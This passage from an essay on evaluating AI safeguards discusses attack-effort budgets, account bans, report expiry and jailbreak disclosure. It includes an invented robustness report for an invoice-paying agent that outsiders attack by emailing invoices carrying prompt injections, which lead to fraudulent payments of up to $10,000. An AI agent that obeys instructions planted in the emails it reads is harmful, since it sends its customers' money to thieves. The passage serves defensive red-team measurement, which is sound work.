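Account bans and limits on the number of requests are harder to classify. An attacker who needs 100 attempts and loses an account after every ten must open ten accounts. This extra work disappears if the attacker finds an easy way around the identity checks or reaches the same model through a company that doesn't check identity. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the red team's accounts open but adds to the team's recorded time whenever it would have banned an account. A second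 team measures how long it takes to replace an account.

Account bans may not affect prompt injection attackers at all, because someone who plants an instruction in an email doesn't need an account with the agent's developer. The account that triggers the alarm belongs to the victim.

An average can hide an easy route, so a report should give the minimum effort as well as the median. The minimum can only fall as more people test the system, so the report must also state how many took part. The results should include testers who fail, whereas Nasr and colleagues' median query counts exclude failed searches. A tester who gives up after 40 hours should be recorded as "more than 40 hours".

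Even an honestly reported budget becomes outdated as AI makes attacks cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, reports that a set of AI agents broke 37% of the published image-classifier defenses they attacked, work that would otherwise need a specialist. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This estimate is a good reason to give each budget an expiry date and to record which AI tools the testers used, although it doesn't measure how fast jailbreaks get cheaper.

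Expiry dates don't help when someone shares an attack the next day. As with smartcards, the report needs separate figures for the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it. It could also include how quickly the developer fixes reported attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

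### A one-page report for an invented agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A report on its robustness could fit on one page:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 with default settings, as sold to customers |
| Threat model | An outsider who can email an invoice and wants money sent to their own account |
| Access | Testers knew the agent's instructions and filters and could read its reasoning |
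| Human budget | Five specialists with current AI tools, up to 40 hours each |
| Time to first fraudulent payment | 6, 19, 31 and 38 hours; one tester failed in 40 |
| Time to repeat the fastest attack | Two minutes, with no special skill |
| Automated attack, 50 scenarios | Success in 0.6% of first attempts, in 2 scenarios within 10 attempts, and in 9 within 200 |
| Same attack, defense off | Success in 41 scenarios within 200 attempts |
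| Utility | 91% of ordinary tasks completed; 94% with the defense off |
| Worst consequence | A payment of up to $10,000 without human approval |
| Bans and limits | Not counted in the figures above |
| Tester and date | Independent laboratory, paid by the developer but free to publish; November 2026 |
| Expiry | May 2027, or any earlier change to the model, tools or filters |

Suppose a certifier gives the agent a single grade based on the median time: A for at least 40 hours, B for at least 20, C for at least 10 and D for anything less. The median is 31 hours, so the agent gets a B. If the certifier used the fastest tester's time instead, the agent would get a D.

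A rival agent that took the same five testers 21 to 26 hours to break would also get a B. It has no attack as quick as the six-hour one, so it would suit a buyer worried about a single talented attacker. But if it completed only 60% of ordinary tasks, many buyers would still prefer the first agent, and they couldn't make that choice from the grade.

It also leaves out what a customer could do about the risk. Six hours of skilled work is worthwhile for a thief who can steal $10,000. If the customer lowered the payment limit to $200, a single theft would no longer be worth the effort, but the attack takes two minutes to repeat, so a thief could send the same invoice to a hundred companies. Requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts would protect the customer better, if that person checks carefully.

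A grade could keep more of this information if it described the attacker. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organization GovAI, sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a system is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. It also recommends reporting separate results for each way a company offers a model, and how often safeguards block harmless requests. For the invoice agent, one level might be "withstood five specialists for five hours each". A buyer could understand that without knowing the grading rule, but would still need the rest of the page to find the two-minute repeat and the $10,000 limit.
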